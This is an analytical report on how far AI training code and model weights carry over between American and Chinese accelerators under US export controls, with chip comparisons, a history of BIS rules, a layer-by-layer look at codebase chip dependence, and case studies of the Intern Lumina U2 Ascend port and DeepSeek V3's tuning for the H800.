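# How far AI training code and model weights carry over to another country's chips under export controls

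## The chips, the software and the export rules

Training modern AI models takes long computations on specialized chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted which of those chips Chinese companies may buy. Developers in the two countries now use partly different hardware. American laboratories use Nvidia's full-strength processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, while Chinese ones combine whatever Nvidia chips they can get with domestic chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line. Software and models cross borders more easily than hardware does, because companies publish them, engineers change employers, and thieves copy files. If a developer in one country receives training code or a finished model made on another country's chips, how much of it still works? How much time and labour does the recipient need to get the rest working, and how much speed does it lose?

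How much carries over depends on whether the recipient gets model weights, training code or an algorithmic insight. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in ordinary files, and a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a cheap disk. Training code is the software that turns data into those weights. Its upper layers describe the model in terms that any chip could carry out, while its lowest layers are written for one particular processor. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes a model better or cheaper, whatever code implements it. An engineer can explain an insight in one sentence, such as that most of a training run tolerates 8-bit arithmetic, but this one saves the recipient much less if their chips have no fast 8-bit arithmetic.

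### What the software is tuned to

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which mostly consists of multiplying matrices, or large tables of numbers. A general-purpose processor uses much of its area to handle varied instructions quickly, while an accelerator uses most of its area for circuits that multiply and add in bulk and for the hardware that supplies them with numbers. Four of an accelerator's properties matter most to people who write software for it.

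A chip's arithmetic rate is the number of operations it can do in a second. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100, which peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, needs at least 0.14 milliseconds to do this. The H20, a cut-down version that Nvidia made for China, needs at least 0.93 milliseconds.

Memory capacity determines how many chips a model needs. The 140 gigabytes of weights above, for example, do not fit into the 80 gigabytes of an H100. Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, limits the speed of any work that does little arithmetic per byte. To produce one token (a piece of text) for a single user, the hardware has to read every weight once. At one byte per weight, the same model takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H100 reads in about 21 milliseconds and an H20, whose memory is faster, reads in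 about 17.5. The H20 is therefore faster at this task, even though its arithmetic rate is less than a sixth of the H100's.

Large training runs use thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange partial results, so the speed of the links between chips matters. Sending one gigabyte from an H100 to its neighbour in the same server takes about 2.2 milliseconds at the full rate. On an H800, which has the same arithmetic speed but slower links, the same transfer takes 5 milliseconds.

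Number formats are the last of the four. BF16 uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Halving the bits halves the memory needed and the data moved, and it usually doubles the arithmetic rate on a chip with circuits for the shorter format. A chip without those circuits can store FP8 numbers but has to convert them before calculating, so its arithmetic is no faster.

Engineers make use of these properties by writing kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the accelerator. A kernel for matrix multiplication might copy a block of 128 by 128 numbers from each matrix into the chip's fast internal memory, multiply the blocks and write out the result. The best block size depends on how much internal memory the chip has, so a kernel that performs very well on one chip can be mediocre on another. Kernels for Nvidia's chips are usually built with CUDA, Nvidia's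 platform of programming tools and libraries. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN.

The parallelism plan sits above the kernels and divides a model and its data among many accelerators. In a run on 1,024 chips, for example, groups of eight chips might split the matrices of each layer, sixteen such groups might hold successive stretches of the model, and eight copies of this arrangement might work on different data. The chips that share a layer exchange the most data, so engineers place them where the links are fastest. A different division may be better on a machine with slower links, or with sixteen chips per server instead of eight.

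Some model designs depend more than others on the links between chips. In a mixture of experts (MoE), each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. With 256 experts and eight in use per token, the chips do about 3 per cent of the expert arithmetic that using all of them would require, but they must send each token's data to the chips that hold its eight experts. The saving in arithmetic outweighs the added traffic on some chips but not on others.

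Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run turns into useful model computation. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion useful operations a second against its peak of 989 trillion has an MFU of about 40 per cent. Code that runs correctly on an unfamiliar chip but reaches an MFU of only 10 per cent would need four times as many hours there as code that reaches 40 per cent. Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer requests, as a chatbot does. It requires the weights and some software to run them, but not the training code, and it can start on a single server.

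A port is the work of making software for one accelerator run well on another, or the result of that work. If the platform stays the same, as between an H100 and an H800, engineers retune the software by changing settings, schedules and some kernels. If both the architecture and the platform change, as between an H100 and an Ascend, they have to rewrite it, replacing kernels and communication code.

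### The chips compared

American export law ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), TPP is twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so TPP equals the peak rate in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits. For the H100, that is 989 times 16, or roughly the 15,832 in the table below.

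| Chip | Peak 16-bit rate (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (TB/s) | Floating-point formats below 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.9 | FP8 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.4 | FP8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,370 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.9 | FP8 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 | FP8 |
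| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 180 | 8 | 1.8 | FP8, FP4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 320–400 (est.) | 5,100–6,400 (est.) | 64 | 1.6 (est.) | 0.4 (est.) | none |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 750 (est.) | 12,000 (est.) | 128 | 3.2 (est.) | 0.8 (est.) | none |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR / 950DT | 500 (est.) | 8,000 (est.) | 128 / 144 | 1.6 / 4.0 | 2.0 | FP8, FP4 |
| Google TPU Ironwood | 2,300 | 36,900 | 192 | 7.4 | 1.2 | FP8 |
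| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 10,700 | 96 | 2.9 | about 1 (est.) | FP8 |

All bandwidth figures are per chip. The 910C and the B200 each combine two silicon dies in one package, and their figures cover both. Link bandwidth is the total for both directions over the fast links inside a server or rack. The TPP values for the H100, H200 and B200 are National Law Review's approximations, and the others are calculated from the peak rates. The remaining figures are commonly published peak ratings, rounded. Those for the 950 come from Huawei's advance roadmap, and those for the 910B and 910C are reported values on which sources differ. Ratings also vary between versions of a product, so the current data sheet is a better source for sizing a real system.

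Peak ratings overstate what some chips do in practice. The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is about three quarters of the H100's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as the H100. Press accounts described the test as one of serving, so it is weak evidence about training, but a shortfall from the rated speed is consistent with a younger software platform.

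McGuire also points out that Huawei's 950 chips have a lower TPP than the earlier 910C, which he reads as a possible sign that Chinese factories struggle to make the more powerful design. He may be right, but TPP doesn't capture two improvements that matter for porting code, which are the 950's support for FP8 and its much faster links. Code written around FP8 could use circuits on the 950 that the 910C lacks. In arithmetic performance alone, the gap between American and Chinese chips is widening. In December 2025, McGuire put the best American chips at about five times the best Chinese ones, and from the two companies' roadmaps he projected a factor of seventeen by the second half of 2027.

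The table also shows that there are several kinds of American AI chip. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. Training code written for TPUs would need as much rewriting to run on H100s in California as on H100s in Shenzhen.

### How the rules shaped the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first of the rules on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). It barred sales to China of chips at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. A chip fell under the ban only if it exceeded the limits on both arithmetic speed and link speed. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed the same and slowed the links. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was an H100 with its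 links cut from 900 to 400.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap. It dropped the 2022 rules' link-speed test and set limits on total processing performance (TPP) and on performance per unit of chip area. The new limits covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has full-speed links and more memory than the H100 but much slower arithmetic. Chinese developers therefore had to adapt their software first to the slow links of the A800 and H800, then to the slow arithmetic of the H20.

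In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. That summer it agreed to grant licences in return for a share of the revenue, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. McGuire argued that Chinese firms were too short of computing power to turn away any American chip, so the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Beijing's conduct since then only partly fits that reading, because it kept restricting imports after Washington offered a far better chip.

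That chip was the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists the conditions: total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, the chips must pass through a US testing laboratory, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, and buyers may not give unauthorized outsiders remote access. It also reports that some researchers expected the policy to let Chinese buyers obtain just under one million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that Chinese factories would make in 2026.

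Deliveries fell far short of that. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more buyers held American licences in July but shipments were negligible. The first deliveries came in August. Each company's American allowance was up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

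### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The most recent change took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", as an executive order instructed.) BIS will judge applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media.

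"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, at one site or across linked ones. That is 758 H100s or H200s by National Law Review's calculation, or 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Frontier training runs use many thousands of chips, so they far exceed the threshold, but a cluster just below it could still serve a large model or test ported software. Data centres that already supply more than the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule's text does not cover computers inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

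BIS also maintains that renting out chips in this way already breached a 2023 rule if a Chinese company was the data centre's main user. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. If BIS is right, some of the overseas clusters on which Chinese firms have trained models were unlawful from the start.

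The November rule also extends licensing to chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely points of diversion, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. The rule makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. It also removes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced, including the export classification that would have covered certain model weights. Stealing weights is still a crime, but the chip rules no longer contain a dedicated control on exporting them.

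Congress may go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over chip exports, the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their processors are, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. None was law at that point. A separate Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented computing, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in November that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation of the B200, might go to China in two or three years, once they are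 no longer the most advanced. The chips a recipient has are therefore likely to change, which limits any judgement of a port based on today's chips.

### What Chinese developers can use

Even lawful imports are hard to count. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, among them Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 chips each, according to the Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong in November, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October, a figure that covers the whole chip generation, not just the H200. If that revenue had paid for the 600,000 chips, they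 would have cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either much of the stock was sold in some other way or at some other time, or the count is too high. The safer conclusion is that tens of thousands of H200s have reached the mainland and that many more could follow if Beijing allowed it. China also has the A800s, H800s and H20s it bought while those were legal.

China also gets smuggled chips. According to a congressman who was present, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but maintained that Nvidia never knowingly sold to anyone it expected to divert them. The congressman's account, reported in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, included no total. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a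 National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide, so it supports only the loose conclusion that a well-connected Chinese developer may have chips that are missing from licence records.

Rented chips have probably mattered more for the largest training runs. After the rules of 2022 and 2023, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among the importers of advanced American chips, and National Law Review links the rise to data centres that sold computing to Chinese customers. In February 2026, Tang and Tran called cloud access a path of least resistance and noted that some Chinese-linked users hid their identities behind intermediaries. There is no good public count of the chips involved. The November rule targets this route, but its effect will depend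 on how many licences BIS grants and how well data centres can identify their customers. Tang and Tran observe that a workload split among many small rentals is hard to detect. However, a large training run is hard to split this way because its chips need to exchange results constantly.

There are more estimates for domestic chips, and McGuire collects several for 2025. The Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. An unknown share of that output used foreign dies, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. McGuire's middle case for 2026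 is one million Huawei chips, and his high case is two million. Even the high case comes to about 4 per cent of the computing power he expects Nvidia to produce that year.

McGuire argues for keeping the controls, and his projections rest on company roadmaps and on assumptions about factories that outsiders cannot inspect. Still, he chose generous figures for Huawei, and halving or doubling them would not remove the shortage. The shortage makes porting more work, because a company without spare chips cannot make up for half-speed code by using twice as many chips, so its engineers have to get the speed back. Tang and Tran judge that the H200 keeps its lead over Ascend in mature software, networking across large clusters and performance per watt, but that the gap narrows where developers have closely tuned a domestic system.

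A recipient that has the chips the code was written for, whether bought, smuggled or rented, faces no hardware barrier. The kernels, number formats and links are the ones the code was designed around, so only the ordinary trouble of setting up someone else's software on one's own network remains. Code for the H100 should run on the H200 almost unchanged, since the two differ mainly in memory. Several Chinese companies have each reportedly obtained 10,000 H200s, which is thirteen times the threshold in the November rule and nearly five times the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model. For those companies, code from an American laboratory that trains on Nvidia chips would be easier to port than code from one that trains on TPUs.

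## Which parts of a training codebase depend on the chip

Most of a large training codebase never addresses the accelerator directly. Engineers write it in Python on top of a framework, a library that supplies ready-made operations such as matrix multiplication and picks the right kernel for whatever chip is present. PyTorch is the most widely used framework. Many developers add Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open library for training language models across thousands of GPUs.

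### The layers from top to bottom

The table shows how far each layer carries over to a restricted version of the same chip and to a chip with its own platform. These are general judgements, and individual codebases will differ.

| Layer | H100 to H800 | H100 to Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | unchanged | mostly unchanged |
| Model definition | unchanged | mostly unchanged |
| Optimizer and hyperparameters | unchanged | mostly unchanged; check the batch size |
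| Reinforcement-learning environments | unchanged | unchanged |
| Framework code | unchanged | small edits, plus the vendor's adapter |
| Parallelism plan | retune | retune |
| Communication library | retune | swap for the vendor's; rewrite custom routines |
| Kernels | retune some | rewrite |
| Compiler and driver | unchanged | swap for the vendor's |
| Fault recovery | unchanged | rewrite in part |

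Data preparation mostly runs on ordinary processors, so it carries over, except for steps that use a neural network. *Intern Lumina U2* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads and generates images and was trained on both Ascend and Nvidia chips. The team used a second model to score candidate training images for quality and a third to turn the images into tokens in advance. A recipient would need working inference code to repeat those steps, but not to use the finished dataset.

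The model definition lists the layers, their sizes and their connections in the framework's terms, so it runs on any chip the framework supports. It may still run more efficiently on one chip than another, because designers often choose layer sizes that make full use of their own hardware.

The optimizer is the rule that turns errors on each batch of data into changes to the weights, and its settings are among the hyperparameters. Yu and colleagues used the same optimizers and learning rates on both platforms, but they set the batch size equal to the number of chips, which was 1,024 on Ascend and 192 on Nvidia. Each step on Ascend therefore covered more than five times as many sequences. Developers often change the learning rate when the batch grows that much, so copied hyperparameters are a good first guess for a recipient with a cluster of a different size, but they may need adjusting.

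Reinforcement-learning environments give the model tasks, such as repairing a program, and score its answers, for instance by running the program's tests. They also run on ordinary processors. An environment that rewards the model for writing fast CUDA kernels would be an exception, since it needs an Nvidia GPU to score them. The model also has to generate the answers, so reinforcement learning depends on fast serving software as well as training code.

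Code written in a framework such as PyTorch needs few edits, but the framework itself favours Nvidia. McMahon explains in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* that PyTorch's developers test and tune new features on CUDA first. Huawei connects its chips through torch_npu, an adapter it maintains outside PyTorch's main code. At a 2024 meeting, a Huawei engineer said that such adapters are often unstable because changes to PyTorch are not automatically tested against them. The recipient of the code has to find versions of the framework, the adapter and the chip's own software that work together.

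The code that splits up the model under a parallelism plan carries over, but the plan's best settings do not. They can change even when the chip stays the same. NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* reports a test that spread one 175-billion-parameter model over 96 H100s and then over as many as 4,608, with the same batch size. Model FLOPs utilization fell from 47 to 42 per cent because the chips spent more time waiting for data from each other.

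The communication library handles data exchanges between chips, such as adding up results from all of them. Nvidia's library is called NCCL and Huawei's is called HCCL. Code that requests a standard exchange through the framework can use either, but routines that engineers wrote beneath the library for extra speed must be rewritten. Kernels, covered in a later section, must be rewritten too. Compilers and drivers don't need porting because the recipient installs the new chipmaker's versions.

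Only part of fault recovery depends on the chip. Saving and reloading the state of a run is ordinary programming, but detecting a failed chip and restarting without it relies on the vendor's diagnostics. Huawei supplies an add-on called MindIO for this, and its *Adapting Torch to MindSpeed-LLM* has engineers insert the add-on into the training script by hand. A recipient could leave this work until last on a small cluster, but would need it sooner for a run on thousands of chips, where one may fail every few hours.

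### Three measures of chip dependence

A training codebase's dependence on a chip can be measured by the share of its lines that mention a particular chip or its platform, the share of its functions that fail on another chip, or how much speed it loses without its chip-specific parts. These measures can give very different answers for the same codebase.

**Share of lines.** The share of lines changed can greatly understate chip dependence, because one line can import a lot of chip-specific software. Huawei's MindSpeed library adapts Megatron-LM to Ascend. To use it, an engineer adds one line to the training script, which imports the library and replaces parts of Megatron with Ascend versions. The 2024 release also required deleting one line. The documentation for that release, Huawei's *MindSpeed*, lists nine supported Megatron features, including the main forms of parallelism, and 18 custom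 operators, half of them prototypes.

The ratio of MindSpeed's size to Megatron-LM's is a poor measure of how much code had to be adapted to Huawei's chips. MindSpeed's operators call CANN's operator packages and torch_npu, which users install separately, so most of the low-level work lies outside its repository. Megatron-LM likewise relies on CUDA libraries, some of them closed. MindSpeed's line count also includes Huawei's own memory-saving and communication features, which are improvements rather than adaptations to the chip.

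The import also works only with particular versions of Megatron. An early Huawei guide, *基于Megatron-LM的大模型迁移* ("Migrating large models based on Megatron-LM"), ties MindSpeed to one exact snapshot of Nvidia's code. The *NPU (Ascend) Quick Start Guide* for Twinkle, a training toolkit, still pairs a numbered Megatron release with a matching MindSpeed branch. A private copy of Megatron that a laboratory has modified for years will match none of these releases. A recipient could still learn from the patches what to replace, but would have to adapt them by hand wherever the private code had diverged.

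**Share of functions that fail.** The most systematic count of these failures, now three years old, comes from *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which tested PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX on Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. The researchers ranked each framework's functions by how often they appeared in a large collection of public Python files, then took the 20 most used and five at random from each tenth of the ranking. After exclusions, 63 to 65 functions per framework remained. For each function, they adapted the framework's own tests, made sure the test ran entirely on the chip being tested, and averaged the time over three runs. The main comparison was between a small Nvidia GPU, the T4, and a third-generation TPU.

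| Framework | Failed on GPU | Failed on TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

These figures include partial failures, in which a function passed some of its tests but not others. For PyTorch on the TPU, 17 per cent of functions failed completely and 27 per cent partially. Even among PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46 per cent failed there. The most common cause across the frameworks was that nobody had written a kernel for the operation on that chip. PyTorch also had many failures because the chip did not support certain number formats.

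Of the PyTorch functions that could be timed on both chips, 81 per cent took more than ten times as long on the TPU as on the GPU. Sorting a list of numbers took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU. Convolution, which is common in image models, took only about one and a half times as long on the TPU. In JAX, by contrast, 92 per cent of functions were faster on the TPU. Google designed JAX around the TPU's compiler, while PyTorch's TPU support came later as a separate library. The slowdowns are therefore due more to the combination of framework and chip than to the chip alone.

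The slowdowns are a poor guide to training speed. Mince and colleagues timed short tests, in which fixed overheads such as moving data to the chip take up a large share of the time. They also attribute some of the delay to recompilation, since the TPU's compiler prepares new code whenever the shape of the data changes. A training run repeats the same shapes millions of times, so recompilation can take up a smaller share of its time. The failure rates are more informative, but they describe PyTorch 1.12, a release from 2022, and the study did not include Ascend. It also counted each function equally, though a typical language model uses only a small fraction of the 2,898 functions the researchers found in PyTorch.

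Since then chipmakers have concentrated on the operations that large language models need. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation's governing members in October 2023 and has expanded torch_npu and MindSpeed. Missing functions are probably a smaller obstacle for a mainstream model today than the 44 per cent figure suggests, though an unusual model could still run into many of them. The study's comparison of two Nvidia generations is less out of date. Failure rates on the T4 and the newer A100 differed by about one percentage point, which supports the table's classification of framework code as moving between Nvidia chips unchanged.

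For a recipient short of chips, the most important measure of chip dependence is how much training slows without the chip-specific code. Suppose the kernels for matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which each token draws on information from others) make up 2 per cent of a codebase's lines but account for 90 hours of a 100-hour training run. If the recipient replaces them with generic kernels that run at a third of the speed, those 90 hours become 270 and the whole run takes 280. If instead the other 98 per cent of the lines run at half speed, the whole run takes 110 hours. The kernels have a larger effect because the chip executes them in every layer at every step, while it may read a configuration file only once.

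MindSpeed's three settings could be used to measure part of this loss directly. Level 0 only makes Megatron run on Ascend, level 1 adds fused operators, which combine several operations into one kernel, and level 2 adds Huawei's own algorithms. Training the same model at levels 0 and 2 would show how much speed comes from the chip-specific additions. But level 0 already uses Huawei's basic kernels, so the test would understate the full dependence.

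### The port of Intern Lumina U2

Intern Lumina U2 shows how these measures apply to a real port. Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners built the model, a mixture of experts with 16.9 billion parameters, about 1.4 billion of them active for each token. They treated the version trained on Ascend 910Bs as the main one and the Nvidia version as a reference. Two authors work at Huawei, so the team had better access to help than an outsider would.

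The team began the port by adding one import. PyTorch code normally sends work to a GPU by naming "cuda", and the import redirects those calls to the Ascend chip, so the team did not have to change "cuda" anywhere in the model's files. This worked for every operation that had an equivalent in torch_npu, but three kinds of problem remained.

Some operators did not exist on Ascend. The software that turns tokens back into images depended on the GPU attention package flash_attn, so the team rebuilt its attention modules on Huawei's kernels. The team also had to rebuild the mixture-of-experts layers, whose GPU version used a kernel written in Triton, a GPU programming language. The new version sorts tokens by expert and handles all the experts in a layer with grouped matrix multiplications. The model has 19 such layers with 256 experts each, and every expert needs two multiplications, so running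 the experts separately could take 9,728 small multiplications per pass through the model. Grouping reduces that to 38 large ones. Huawei's kernel covered only the forward pass, which computes the model's output, so the team wrote the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights.

Huawei had versions of other operators, but they behaved differently. Attention uses a mask, a table that marks which tokens may draw on which others. In PyTorch's standard function "true" means allowed, and in Huawei's kernel it means blocked. Code that passed the mask along unchanged would have run without an error message while letting tokens draw on exactly the ones they should not. Huawei's routine for sequences of varying length ignored the mask altogether. The team needed a different mask for each sample, so they used an alternative that looked slower but reliably applied the whole mask. These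 faults are more dangerous than a missing operator, which stops the program on the first day, because a wrong mask can waste weeks of training before anyone notices.

The last problem was memory, which Yu and colleagues call the binding constraint on their training setup. They divided the weights and the optimizer's data among groups of 24 or 32 chips. Larger groups leave more free memory on each chip but require more communication. They also had the software release unused memory every 20 steps instead of every 100, to keep the memory from breaking up into pieces too small to use. Such settings take few lines of code, but they determine the longest sequence a chip can handle.

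Some of the new code suited Ascend better than the original platform. The training software stores a layer's 256 experts as one block, which Huawei's grouped kernel reads directly. To run the same weights on GPUs, the team's software has to split the block into separate experts and make a second copy of them.

The finished models scored similarly. Both got 89 on GenEval, a test of whether generated images match their prompts. The Ascend version scored higher on a test of reading charts (86.2 to 81.2), and the Nvidia version scored higher on a test of college-level questions (55.5 to 52.2). The Ascend run used 1,050 billion tokens and the Nvidia run 650 billion, so the scores cannot show whether the chip made a difference. They do show that the port produced a competent model with most of the design and training recipe intact.

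### What open code reveals about closed laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the code that trains their best models. Open projects are good evidence about the general structure of such code, because any large run needs a data pipeline, a parallelism plan and fast kernels, and they also show where ports tend to break. They do not show how many of its own kernels a closed laboratory has written, or how cleanly it has separated them from the rest of its code. The likely degree of separation is inferred here from each laboratory's incentives. Anthropic trains on three kinds of chip, so it has a strong reason to keep chip-specific code behind a common interface, and a recipient might find much of that code already separated. A laboratory that has used only one kind has less reason to do this, and its assumptions about the chip may be scattered through the code.

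Even the hardware used to train a given model is often unknown. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, looked for evidence of training hardware in 3,876 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Their software searched each model's description, its code on GitHub and any linked paper for terms that indicate hardware, and passed unclear cases to a language model. The search found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 models, about 41 per cent, and no sign of any chip for more than 40 per cent.

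The Nvidia figure may overstate the use of Nvidia chips for training, because the search treated the word "cuda" as strong evidence. Much PyTorch code contains that word by default, and it can remain in code that runs on Ascend, as it did in the Lumina port. Popular downloads also include many small models, so the sample provides little evidence about frontier models. The audit found only one well-known laboratory, China's Zhipu AI, that disclosed training on Ascend in its documentation. Press reports say that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but its technical reports do not mention training on Ascend.

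Disclosure is no better for closed models. Ríos and colleagues note that the research group Epoch AI lists training hardware for only 38 per cent of the closed models in its database of notable systems, and some of those entries come from outside reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic both use several suppliers' chips, but neither says which chips trained which model. An outside analyst estimating the cost of a port may therefore have to consider several possible source chips. Someone with the code can usually identify the source chip from the kernels and build files, but the weights alone may offer few clues.

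## Retuning code for a restricted version of the same chip

Code written for the H100 runs on the H800 and the H20 without rewriting, because all three chips share an architecture and run the same CUDA programs. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Nvidia turned A100s into A800s by blowing fuses on the chips, and the H800 took only minor re-engineering. The H100 tuning no longer fits, however, because engineers chose the schedules and the parallelism plan for a chip with a different balance of arithmetic, memory and links.

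The mismatch can be small. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that the A800 and H800 performed so similarly to the originals that Chinese buyers had almost no reason to smuggle the originals while the A800 and H800 were legal. The H20 differs much more from the H100, and in the opposite way.

### The H800 and its slower links

DeepSeek's V3 is a well-documented example of a model designed to fit the H800. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Almost every layer has 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them, plus one expert that all tokens share. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight chips.

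Chips in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link, and data moves between servers over InfiniBand, a slower network. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the H800's NVLink speed as 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, compared with 50 for each InfiniBand card. The H100's NVLink carries 450 in each direction. The H800 also has slower 64-bit arithmetic, which language-model training hardly uses. To compensate for the slower NVLink, DeepSeek put eight InfiniBand cards in each server, one per chip.

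DeepSeek's first response was to avoid tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices of each layer among several chips. Those chips must add up their partial results before the next step, so they wait for NVLink many times in every pass through the model. Each exchange takes 2.25 times as long on an H800 as on an H100. DeepSeek instead divided the model's layers, in order, among 16 groups of chips and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. This needs more memory per chip, so the engineers stored some intermediate results in 8 bits and recalculated others when needed.

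**Limiting the servers per token.** Spreading the experts over eight servers creates a lot of traffic, because a token's eight experts could each sit on a different one. DeepSeek's routing rule sends each token to at most four servers. The sending chip transmits one copy of the token to each of those servers over InfiniBand, and NVLink then carries the data to the right chips within each server.

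The saving follows from the number of bytes. V3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers. DeepSeek sends them to an expert at one byte each and returns the result at two bytes each, so each copy needs 21,504 bytes for the round trip. Dividing by the link speed gives the time per token in one layer:

| Transfer | Bytes per token | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand, eight servers | 172,032 | 3.44 µs | 3.44 µs |
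| InfiniBand, four servers | 86,016 | 1.72 µs | 1.72 µs |
| NVLink, eight experts | 172,032 | 0.38 µs | 0.86 µs |

These times assume full link speed and count every copy, including a few that would not need to leave their server or chip. In practice, both links run about a fifth slower on the H800. NVLink forwards some tokens while InfiniBand is still delivering others, so the slower link determines how long this step takes. With the limit of four servers, that is InfiniBand, at 1.72 microseconds on either chip. The H800's slower NVLink therefore adds almost no time.

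The routing limit is part of the model as well as the code, because it affects which experts each token reaches and therefore what the experts learn. A recipient can change the parallelism plan between runs, but removing the routing limit from a finished model would send some tokens to experts they never reached in training.

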